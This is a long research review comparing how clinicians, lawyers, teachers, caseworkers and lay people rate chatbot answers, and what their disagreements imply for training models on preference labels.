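The participants rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, and were about as willing to follow the AI's advice. Length can't explain the similar ratings, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, but the participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

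In one comparison, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied in one tidy sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor said no, and explained in abbreviated notes that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. Anyone who doesn't know this could mistake GPT-3's answer for sensible caution.

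The study's accuracy labels are less solid than its title suggests. An answer counted as "low accuracy" if one physician said it was accurate and the other three said "maybe". Physicians' opinion of AI also seems to have affected their ratings. When three of the original four rated the AI's and the doctors' answers knowing which were which, they marked the AI's lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference on any of the three, so the lay participants were not alone in finding the AI as good as a doctor. But these six were comparing all the AI's answers with all the doctors', so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have picked out the AI's weaker answers.

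*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann et al., 2024) offers a cleaner test, because patients and physicians rated the same answers on the same scales. The team took 100 questions that specialists had answered on a German patient advice website and had GPT-4 answer them too. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialists, three for each of five fields, rated how empathetic each answer was and whether it would have helped. The specialists also judged correctness and potential harm.

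Patients and specialists both preferred the chatbot's answers. Patients rated them 4.04 for usefulness and those of the website's doctors 2.98. Specialists considered the chatbot's answers more correct, and flagged them as potentially harmful in about 5% of ratings, against 16.6% for the doctors' answers. The groups differed over 16 chatbot answers that at least one specialist had flagged. Specialists rated those answers 3.93 for usefulness and the rest 4.59, but patients found them as useful and empathetic as the others. Spotting the danger often required specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones larger than three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer.

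The study's design explains part of the drop in the specialists' ratings, since a physician who had just called an answer harmful was unlikely to call it useful. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists had raised a concern. With so few answers, a small drop in the patients' ratings could also have gone unnoticed. Still, a model trained only on the patients' ratings would not have learned to avoid those answers.

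### When clinicians prefer the chatbot too

Physicians don't reliably prefer what other physicians write. Ayers and colleagues (2023) compared physicians' replies to 195 questions from r/AskDocs with ChatGPT's. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's replies in 78.6% of evaluations, according to *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026), and rated them higher for quality and empathy.

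The chatbot's replies had a median length of 211 words, against 52 for the physicians, who were volunteering on Reddit and had reason to be brief. The evaluators did not separately assess whether the replies were factually correct, and some evaluators had also co-written the study. The study therefore can't show how much the evaluators were rewarding better medicine and how much they were rewarding length and kindness.

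Ruben and colleagues later had lay people, recruited through Prolific and Mechanical Turk, rate replies to 65 of the same questions. They signed up 2,484 people and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, could summarise the patient's question and remembered who had supposedly written the reply. Each participant read one reply and rated it from 1 to 5 while imagining being the patient. The lay raters also preferred the chatbot, giving it 3.25 for empathy and the physicians 2.60.

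The researchers varied both who wrote each reply and who participants believed had written it. Telling participants that a physician was the author raised the scores for both kinds of reply, but they still preferred the chatbot's. Among participants who believed a physician had written the reply, the chatbot's replies scored 4.19 for quality and real physicians' replies scored 3.22.

Eleven trained students coded each reply for 13 features on a three-point scale, without knowing who had written it. The replies differed most in how rushed they seemed, with physicians' replies scoring 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. The chatbot also acknowledged people's feelings more often and structured its replies more clearly, but used no less medical jargon. Lay raters rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic when they were warmer and seemed less hurried. Lay raters and health professionals had the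 same preference on this forum, but nobody measured whether the same features had influenced the professionals.

The pattern extends well beyond one forum. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of empathy in text, and 13 favoured the chatbot. Both exceptions were in dermatology. In a pooled analysis of the 13 studies with usable data, chatbots led by the equivalent of about two points on a ten-point scale. A limitation noted in the review is that the studies relied on proxy raters, who judge empathy on a patient's behalf. The cancer patients' scores suggest how misleading such ratings can be.

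Physicians can also strongly prefer a shorter answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 questions that health professionals, nearly all physicians, had sent to a hospital's drug information centre in Hannover. GPT-3.5's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the centre's. Three physicians with one, four and 23 years of experience compared the answers, and each preferred the centre's at least 97% of the time. Their median rating for information quality was 5 out of 5 for the centre's answers and 2 for GPT-3.5's.

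The difference in questions probably explains much of the contrast with Reddit. Almost all of the Hannover questions concerned a particular patient, often someone on several drugs, so a long general answer would have been little use. But the evaluators, who also co-wrote the study, recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time. Some of the margin may therefore come from distrust of AI, since the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study rated AI answers lower when they knew the source.

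### What a lay rater can check

A lay rater can tell from the question and answer alone whether a reply is kind, clear and responsive to everything the person asked, and whether it says what to do next. To judge a dose, they would need to look up the correct figure. To judge whether "see your doctor next week" is urgent enough, they would need to know how often the symptom turns out to be serious. Omissions are even harder to judge. A rater who doubts a stated dose can check it, but nothing in the long, warm answer about ibuprofen would prompt them to ask about its interaction with warfarin.

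Patients can judge one kind of completeness by reading a reply, but another kind takes training to judge. Bai, Wang and colleagues asked patients whether a reply dealt with all of the patient's questions, and asked oncologists whether it left out anything clinically significant. The ibuprofen answer would be complete by the first measure but not by the second.

In Afolabi and colleagues' study, lay trust in ChatGPT's replies tracked logical consistency rather than accuracy. People who can't check accuracy probably infer it from what they can judge, and a reader can judge whether an argument is consistent without knowing whether its premises are true.

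Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, found a similar split when both groups used the same scales. Three specialists and three patients compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease with those in a popular Chinese guide, written mostly by specialists. Both groups rated the chatbot's answers more complete, but the specialists rated the guide more accurate, while the patients rated the chatbot slightly more accurate. The patients may have assumed that fuller answers were more reliable. The specialists' preference was weak, though, and they may have favoured the guide because they recognised how their colleagues write.

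The chatbot in the Hannover study made mistakes that a lay reader would find hard to spot. It described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. Both statements are plain and confident, and nothing in their wording suggests an error.

Even physicians differed in how many errors they caught. The evaluator with 23 years of experience found false information in 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers, the one with four years found it in 23, and the one with one year found it in 32. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.94 on which answer was better, but only 0.49 on whether an answer contained an error. If the three had been supplying preference labels, their labels would have been almost the same, because the better answer was obvious. Their differences over errors would have mattered in a rubric, or in a comparison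 between two answers of similar quality.

A physician's knowledge doesn't guarantee a complete answer either. The most serious mistakes in the Hannover centre's own answers were mainly omissions. One answer didn't mention that taking aspirin with tinzaparin, which prevents blood clots, raises the risk of bleeding. The ibuprofen answer had a similar omission.

### Where the groups agreed

If lay raters make mistakes mainly about what they can't check, they should agree with clinicians about qualities visible in the text, and about accuracy when the accurate answers are also the clear ones. Few studies can test this prediction well, because in most of them the two groups answered different questions.

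| Study | Clinicians | Lay raters | Same questions for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afolabi and colleagues | 5 | 10 | None |
| Bai, Wang and colleagues | 3 | 20 patients | Empathy |
| Armbruster and colleagues | 15, three per answer | 64 patients | Empathy and usefulness |
| Yan and colleagues | 3 | 3 patients | Preference, accuracy, completeness, empathy and overall quality |

The studies with shared questions mostly fit this pattern. The bowel disease patients and their specialists agreed about completeness. On the German website, patients and specialists both preferred the chatbot's answers, and the specialists found them more correct and kinder, so a developer who rewarded patients' preferences there would usually have rewarded accuracy too. The 16 flagged answers were exceptions in a generally good set.

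*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (2026) reports a weaker kind of agreement. In a blinded evaluation involving 20 patients, raters found chatbots' answers to common questions empathetic and trustworthy, and rheumatologists judged them medically correct. Seventeen of the patients also scored highly on a questionnaire about finding and using health information online. When nearly all the answers are good, a patient who trusts everything will agree with the specialists, so the result doesn't show whether these patients would have noticed a bad answer.

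A failure to spot medical errors can't explain why the cancer patients distrusted the chatbot's help with decisions, because the oncologists found few errors. Those patients had all exchanged messages with oncologists, and may have known better than the panel of specialists what someone choosing a treatment needs from a reply.

Yan and colleagues' results also suggest that patients know things about a good answer that doctors don't. Patients had helped write the guide's answers to 20 of the questions, mainly on psychological matters, and on those the six raters clearly preferred the guide to the chatbot. Across all 263 questions, the raters were almost evenly divided, choosing the chatbot 48.4% of the time. All six chose the same answer for only 29 questions, compared with about eight expected by chance, so much of the disagreement was between individuals and not just between doctors and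 patients.

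## What do lawyers and teachers reward that clients and learners do not?

A tenant who asks whether her landlord can evict her over a dog can tell whether the reply is clear and answers her question, but probably not whether it relies on the right law. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on how lay people judge such replies, with 288 participants in all.

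The researchers wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts in a Reddit forum for legal advice. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in one area of law. The lawyers didn't see ChatGPT's answers or know the study's design, although one of them is also an author of the paper. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, then rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

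| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.15, not significant |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.37 |

The effect size is the average difference between a participant's scores for the two sources, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, 0.55 means that about 71% of participants scored the chatbot higher on average, and 0.37 means about 64% did. The average gap was small, at half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second.

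In the third experiment, 110 new participants guessed whether a lawyer or a chatbot had written each answer. Given one answer from each, they would have picked out the lawyer's 59% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, although the paper's subtitle states that lay people can distinguish chatbots from lawyers.

The preference for the chatbot disappeared among participants who knew the source, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than those who didn't. Raters who supply preference labels are closer to the group that didn't know, because they see only the text and have no professional qualification to give extra credit for.

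### Shorter, harder to read and more willing to advise

In several of the medical comparisons, the chatbot wrote far more than the doctors. Here it wrote less, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, so a preference for long answers can't explain the result. Its answers were also harder to read, averaging 72 (very difficult) on Lix, a formula based on word and sentence length, while the lawyers' averaged 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

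Their published examples also suggest that answers with a next step may have had an advantage, because the rating question was about acting on the advice. In the question about the dog, the landlord had first allowed the pet and later pointed to a clause forbidding it. The lawyer only set out the arguments over whether a spoken promise can change a lease. The chatbot was vaguer about the law but told the tenant to seek legal advice or contact a housing charity such as Shelter if negotiation failed.

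Another question came from someone whose council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The chatbot advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits usually needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Following the chatbot's advice might mean giving up a fence that the law allowed. A lay rater would need to know the planning rules to notice the problem.

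The averages don't show which answer participants preferred on any one question. The researchers also did not have lawyers rate the two sets of answers or check them for accuracy, so the experiments compare what lay people like with what lawyers write, which is not necessarily what lawyers would prefer to read. The one-paragraph format suited the chatbot better than the lawyers. Schneiders and colleagues point out that a lawyer would rarely give a client a one-paragraph summary. Lawyers have a licence and a reputation to protect, and they tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument.

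### What lawyers want from a chatbot's answer

Cheong and colleagues (2024) asked legal professionals directly what a chatbot should tell a member of the public. In seven online workshops, the professionals discussed sample cases and identified 25 considerations. According to Schneiders and colleagues' summary, a chatbot should give facts about the relevant law, but it should not advise on the person's own situation or pretend to be human. The participants also asked whether the model knows about recent changes in the law and whether it has the relevant facts, including where the person lives and which laws apply there.

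By that standard, both answers about the dog went too far, because both applied the law to the tenant's own case. A reply that satisfied the workshop lawyers would explain how a named country's law treats pets in rented homes and leave the question of her lease to a solicitor. Participants asked whether they felt confident acting on that reply would probably rate it poorly. A company that trained a model on those ratings would reward it for giving the kind of advice these lawyers thought it should not give.

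The lawyers' standard also has a drawback for clients. A tenant can look up the general law on pets herself, but she needs help applying it to her contract and a half-remembered promise, and she may not be able to afford a solicitor. In an earlier survey that Schneiders and colleagues cite, 45% of lay people said they would be likely to ask a language model for legal advice. Lawyers and clients may therefore disagree about an answer even when both know every statement in it is correct.

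### English teachers and crowdworkers

Before chatbots were in common use, Karpinska and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers to rate stories written by people and by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), the crowdworkers' scores showed no preference for the human stories when they rated the two kinds separately, while the teachers clearly preferred the human stories even then.

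The 2023 paper reports similar tests with certified teachers of English as a second language, who were used to correcting students' essays. They showed a very clear preference for the human stories on every quality except grammar, where two of three teachers still scored the human stories higher. GPT-2 could write grammatical sentences but had trouble connecting them into a story.

English teachers don't need specialist knowledge to see that a story makes no sense, so the crowdworkers could presumably have seen it too if they had read closely. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form rather than its content. Part of the teachers' advantage may therefore have been a habit of careful reading, which a company could encourage in lay raters by paying for more time.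 More time wouldn't help them judge an answer about planning rules for fences, because that requires knowing the rules.

### What each group puts in a rubric

Many comparisons of practitioners and lay people are weakened because the researchers chose what each group would rate. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, avoided this by asking both groups to write their own criteria. They recruited five dietitians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five maths teachers, with an average of eight. Of the ten lay participants, five had received professional nutrition advice and five had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant as students.

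Each participant worked through three tasks in one field. The nutrition tasks were about a breakfast cereal, a diet for someone with Crohn's disease, and weight loss. In the maths tasks, a model had to give a hint on a half-solved equation, respond to a student's error, or explain quadratic equations. Participants first read only the prompt and wrote down what a good answer should contain. They then read answers from three language models and added to or changed their criteria. Five language models went through the same two steps.

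For the cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of both fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted the answer to "detail every ingredient" and give all the nutrition facts. An answer that recommended a very sugary cereal and copied out its label would meet the lay participant's criterion but fail the dietitian's.

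For the half-solved equation, a lay participant wanted the answer to go through the solution from the beginning and point out where the student was in it. A teacher wrote, "Response should stop at step 1", because the student didn't need the other steps until they had finished that one. One of the language models produced the opposite request, for "a step-by-step breakdown of the next steps".

Practitioners also rewarded leaving out true information. One dietitian wrote, "Don't provide the term glycemic index", while a language model generated a requirement that the answer explain how refined grains relate to it. Another dietitian ruled out certain diets by name after seeing a model recommend them. A teacher objected to an explanation of the discriminant, which determines how many real solutions a quadratic equation has. These experts were thinking about what the reader would do with the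 information, whereas a rater who values completeness would have given answers higher marks for including it.

Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts wrote criteria to prevent misconceptions and support long-term learning, while lay users focused on whether they could understand and use the answer. The paper proposes a workflow that gives each group a role based on these differences. It also counts how many criteria the average participant wrote on each subject, before and after reading the models' answers, but these counts support only part of the contrast between the groups.

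| Subject of the criteria | Experts, before | Experts, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nutrition: asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Nutrition: easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Maths: correct concepts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
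| Maths: correct mathematical language | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maths: reasons and justification | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Maths: visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Before reading any answers, only the lay users wrote criteria about formatting. Reading real answers drew the experts' attention to presentation. They then wrote roughly as many formatting criteria as the lay users, and the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria as the lay users about whether an answer was easy to understand. Reading answers did not give the lay users the knowledge they lacked, and they wrote nothing about the safety of a diet or the accuracy of mathematical concepts at either stage.

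Preference labellers always see the answers they are judging, so the later counts are more relevant. They suggest that expert labellers would also reward clear, well-presented answers, and would differ from lay raters mainly in penalising unsafe advice and conceptual errors.

With five people in each group, one talkative participant could change any of these averages. The lay participants were also unusually well educated, as nine of the ten had at least a bachelor's degree. Those who judged the maths answers were adults looking back on being taught. After reading the models' answers, one of them wrote that a reply "should leave the student to finish the rest of the problem", which is close to what the teacher wanted, but a teenager with homework due the next day might have disagreed.

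### Teachers pretending to be students

Google has collected teachers' judgements on a larger scale for LearnLM, a version of its Gemini models trained for teaching. For the first LearnLM technical report, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), teachers compared LearnLM-Tutor with Gemini 1.0. They significantly preferred LearnLM-Tutor on four of five broad criteria but had no preference on accuracy, so they were rewarding better teaching rather than more accurate content.

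The next report, *LearnLM* (2024), explains how preference labels entered the training. Google's team had concluded from interviews with schools and education companies that nobody could write one definition of good tutoring for every age, subject and culture. It therefore started each training conversation with an instruction a teacher might give, such as not to reveal the answer. Raters then judged how well the model's replies followed that instruction. The team trained a reward model on these labels and found reinforcement learning significantly more effective than training on examples alone. Under this method, the teacher or developer who writes the instruction decides what good teaching is, and the rater judges whether a long conversation follows the instruction, which can involve subtle distinctions.

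To test LearnLM, Google recruited people with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors. Some role-played students in 49 scenarios and talked to two models in turn, without knowing which was which. Others read the transcripts and judged the teaching. These reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by an average of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, by 13%. The percentages measure the average strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons that LearnLM won.

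The tutors playing students preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and either of the other two models. They mentioned that a model challenged the learner in 33% of explanations when they preferred LearnLM, against 16% when they preferred a rival. They mentioned clarity, the amount of information and conversational style slightly more often when they preferred a rival, and one tutor found LearnLM "a bit patronizing".

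Google repeated the exercise in May 2025 for *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), after building LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time, 189 educators played students in 1,333 match-ups, and 206 educators and other teaching experts reviewed them. Excluding ties, reviewers thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better tutor in 71.3% of its match-ups with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 74.2% with OpenAI's o3 and 81.8% with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its closest rival, ChatGPT-4o (the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app), 61.0% of the time.

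The two groups again disagreed when Google asked which tutor had better helped the student reach their learning goal. Among the educators playing students, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first place, but the reviewers put Gemini clearly first. One educator who had played a student with ChatGPT-4o wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but as a tutor thought it "not good at all".

Lack of knowledge can't explain this difference, since both groups were educators. The people playing students wanted to finish a task, and a direct answer helped. An experienced teacher in that position apparently becomes more like a learner. Hiring teachers may therefore not be enough for a company collecting labels, because it also matters whether they use the chatbot themselves or watch someone else use it.

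The design may have widened the gap. Reviewers filled in a 25-item rubric based on research about learning before they stated a preference, so they had just spent several minutes thinking about principles such as active learning. The educators playing students had no such reminder. Google also wrote the scenarios and the rubric and then tested its own model, though the participants did not know whose model they were judging. Nobody in these evaluations was trying to learn, so the results can't show whether the model reviewers preferred would have taught a student more. The *LearnLM* report acknowledges that it is unclear how well its rubric scores translate into learning.

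### Real pupils

Google and Eedi, a maths platform used in British schools, tested LearnLM in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a written hint, an online chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it. The pupil then tried the question again, attempted others on the same topic if necessary, and later moved on to the next topic.

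| Help received | Correct on second attempt | Correct on any later question on the topic | Correct on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best test of whether pupils learned something they could use later. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), so the trial doesn't rule out that it was slightly worse. Its lead over written hints is much more certain. Only 27 pupils answered the final survey. Those who received tutoring of either kind rated its helpfulness 3.9 out of 5, against 3.6 for hints, and the ratings don't separate LearnLM from the human tutors.

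The tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in the rest. They most often edited messages because of pace, which accounted for 44.3% of the edits. LearnLM kept asking Socratic questions, meant to lead pupils to find their own mistakes, after the pupils had lost patience. One tutor described a child who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still proposing to go into more depth. Another 19.5% of the edits changed the tone or persona, for example to greet a pupil the tutor had helped before.

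The reviewers in Google's earlier evaluations had rewarded models for this sort of questioning. The tutors admired it too, and several said they had learned from it, but they cut it short when a real teenager was about to give up. That problem is less likely to appear in a transcript where an adult plays the student, because the adult has agreed to keep talking, for at least ten turns in Google's 2024 evaluation. Teachers' judgements can therefore depend on whether they are teaching a real learner.

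### When learners misjudge what they have learned

A larger trial compared what students thought they had learned with what they could do afterwards. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey one of two tutors built on GPT-4, or no AI. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions to the problems and hidden instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers.

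*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher gave a lesson, and the students practised with whatever help their group had, then took an exam without help. The exam problems tested the same ideas as the practice problems, and both counted towards students' grades. The researchers also surveyed the students on how they thought they had done.

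| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice marks | Exam marks | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | Learned just as much |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference | Did significantly better |

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, even though it was right only 51% of the time. They then did worse in the exam than students who had worked from their notes, and didn't realise it. The students with GPT Tutor also overestimated how well they did, as they only matched the students who had used notes.

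A company that judged these tools by students' impressions would have wrongly concluded that GPT Base did no harm and that GPT Tutor beat a textbook. But the students' impressions did put the two tools in the right order. Only those with GPT Tutor thought they had gained an advantage, and they did do better in the exam than those with GPT Base. A learner's preference label might therefore have favoured the better tutor. The trial can't confirm this because no student used both tools, and students who had tried GPT Base might have missed its ready answers with GPT Tutor.

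Preference labels only compare answers with each other, so they can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, whoever supplies the labels. Even perfect labels from the best teachers would show that GPT Tutor's hints were better than GPT Base's answers, but not that students who used GPT Tutor did no better than students who had only their notes, or that students who used GPT Base did worse. Bastani and colleagues could make these comparisons because some of their students had no chatbot.

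GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in giving hints and in having the correct solutions, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. It took place in one school and measured learning only on the same day. Current models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023. That would raise the practice marks, but students who copy a correct answer may still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

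### When enjoyment and learning go together

Learners are sometimes right about what helps them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. About 68% of those allowed to use it did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

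The students with access also rated the work 13% more enjoyable. They estimated how much AI had raised their scores with results close to the measured effect, while students without access overestimated how much it would have raised theirs. The kinds of student who gained most also thought they had gained most. In this experiment, a developer who rewarded what students enjoyed or found useful would also have rewarded learning.

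How students used the chatbot probably explains much of the contrast with the Turkish school, where most students asked for answers. Among the undergraduates with access to AI, 57% used it to explain concepts and 31% to draft text. Test gains lasted for students who mainly used it to understand. Those who had it do the work wrote somewhat better essays at the time but had lost that advantage a week later. The undergraduates were also older and had volunteered for an hour of learning. Learners who want to understand will tend to prefer replies that explain, so their preferences should be closer to the teacher's.

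Learners' labels are hard to use without knowing what the learner wanted. Two students may both prefer the reply that solves the equation, one to study the method and the other to copy the solution, and their labels will be identical. Teachers' labels have less of this problem because teachers judge what the student should learn. But teachers may be wrong about what produces learning, and only testing the students can show that. GPT Tutor followed teachers' advice on how to help, yet students who used it did no better in the exam than students who had no AI tutor.

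Trials evaluate a whole tool over days or weeks, but a reward model needs a score for each reply, so trials can't replace preference labels in training. They can show which kind of rater's labels to trust. If students learn more from the tutors that teachers prefer than from those that learners prefer, a company has a reason to pay teachers to label. Neither LearnLM's trial nor the Turkish one made that comparison directly.

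Researchers can judge legal advice by its outcomes, as they can judge teaching by an exam, though the outcomes take longer to arrive. They could give tenants different kinds of advice and record how many kept their homes, met their deadlines or spent money on a hopeless case. Schneiders and colleagues measured only how confident people would feel acting on advice, and nobody in their experiments had to act on it.

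## Which harms do caseworkers and other insiders notice that outsiders miss?

Caseworkers help people claim food assistance, unemployment benefits and other public support, or work with families in which a child may be in danger. Unlike raters comparing answers on a screen, they often see what happens to clients who follow bad advice. Outsiders can miss a harm because it depends on an institution's rules or the local meaning of words or pictures, because the text leaves something out, or because the damage comes later.

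### Rules that the answer doesn't mention

Suppose a woman who has lost her job asks a chatbot whether she can get food stamps with $10,000 in the bank. The US food stamp programme, SNAP, has a federal limit on savings. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* gives it as $2,750, or $4,250 for a household with an elderly or disabled member. States can choose not to apply the limit, and in early 2025 only 13 still imposed it on most applicants. She would probably qualify in California, but not in Texas. If the chatbot quoted the federal limit and told her she had too much money, a lay rater who looked up that limit would mark the answer correct, and she might never apply for benefits she could have received.

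Dave Guarino wrote the tests of AI models for Propel, which makes software for people who receive SNAP. He asks every new model a question about SNAP's asset limit and wants the answer to explain that most applicants don't face one. He also notes that insiders may want different answers to the same question, because a state agency has to think about all its clients while a legal aid attorney has to think about one.

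Propel later published 25 test cases that draw on this kind of knowledge. In one, a SNAP recipient in California has just found a job, and her paperwork lists her income reporting threshold as "N/A". She doesn't have to report the new income until her next regular report or recertification, but of the seven models Propel tested, only OpenAI's o1 chose that answer. A rater who didn't know the rule would probably prefer "immediately", which sounds honest and safe.

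The models scored between 48% and 80% on the 25 cases. Those scores are out of date. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino reports strong improvement on the asset question after testing about 45 models. The cases are still useful as a record of what an insider counts as a wrong answer, but they are weak evidence of how insiders' judgments differ from outsiders'. One man wrote them, he describes himself as far from the foremost expert on SNAP, and no lay raters judged the same answers. One case involves a letter demanding repayment of about $3,000 in overpaid benefits. It checks only whether the reply is easy to read, so a reply that left out the right to appeal would pass.

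Lawyers also worry about rules that a reader can't see in the answer. The legal professionals in Cheong and colleagues' workshops raised both confidentiality and the ban on practising law without a licence, which clients would be unlikely to think of. A solicitor must generally keep it secret if a tenant says she stopped paying rent out of anger, but if she types the same thing into a chatbot, her landlord's lawyers may be able to demand the record. She takes that risk even if the chatbot's reply is correct. A rater would have to know about confidentiality to reward an answer for warning her.

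### Local meanings

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, made one of the few direct comparisons between insiders and outsiders. They collected 1,851 posts with pictures from the online network of a 17-year-old gang member in Chicago. Two local people labelled each post for aggression, loss and substance use. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other was a woman in her late twenties who did outreach for a violence-prevention organisation. Two master's students in social work labelled the same posts.

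| Share of posts labelled as | Community expert 1 | Community expert 2 | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 13.4% | 20.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Loss | 18.6% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| Substance use | 12.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% | 17.2% |

The community experts and the students largely agreed about loss and substance use, but the experts saw aggression far more often. The disagreement rates in the paper imply that about 10% of posts were marked aggressive by both experts, and only about 1% by both students. When the groups disagreed about aggression, the experts saw it and the students didn't in about 95% of cases.

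Hand signs explain much of the gap. The experts read "throwing up" a gang's sign as affiliation with the gang and "throwing down" the same sign as disrespect. The students were no more likely to label a post aggressive when it contained a hand gesture. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more non-experts would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would have missed the same signs.

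The experts also recognised grief in pictures that looked ordinary. One identified a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, and labelled the post as loss. Both recognised hand-drawn faces as local rap artists who had been killed. Labelling instructions can't teach a rater to recognise the people in a picture. Recognising a person was the most common reason for disagreement between the students and the experts in an earlier paper from the same project, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018).

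The students had far more formal preparation. They had worked with young people, spent a week observing users from the dataset, and then practised on 100 posts with feedback from a trainer. The researchers gave the community experts no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn how people from the area would define it. The students' professional training didn't make up for their lack of lived experience. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, argue for hiring formerly gang-involved young people as experts for this reason. But one person can have both kinds of knowledge, as the outreach worker did.

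Knowing what a post meant locally sometimes made it look less harmful. The students considered a raised middle finger disrespectful, while the experts thought it neutral. When the groups disagreed about whether to label a picture containing a joint as substance use, it was almost always the students who had applied the label. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019), experts reviewed 329 posts already labelled as aggressive and called 39 controversial, sometimes because they now read the post as harmless.

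The researchers did not check whether violence followed any of the posts, so their study does not show that the community experts' higher rate of aggression labels was correct. They suggest that the experts may have labelled posts as aggressive when in doubt, since missing a real threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the students may have avoided the label for fear of stereotyping Black teenagers. The experts also worked quickly and admitted to choosing some labels by mistake. Wrongly labelling a post as aggressive can also harm people. Patton and colleagues describe a case in New York in which police misread gestures on Facebook and arrested more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

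These raters judged people's posts rather than chatbots' answers, but judging a chatbot's answer also requires understanding the user's message. A rater who mistakes a memorial for a threat will prefer the wrong reply, however carefully they compare the replies.

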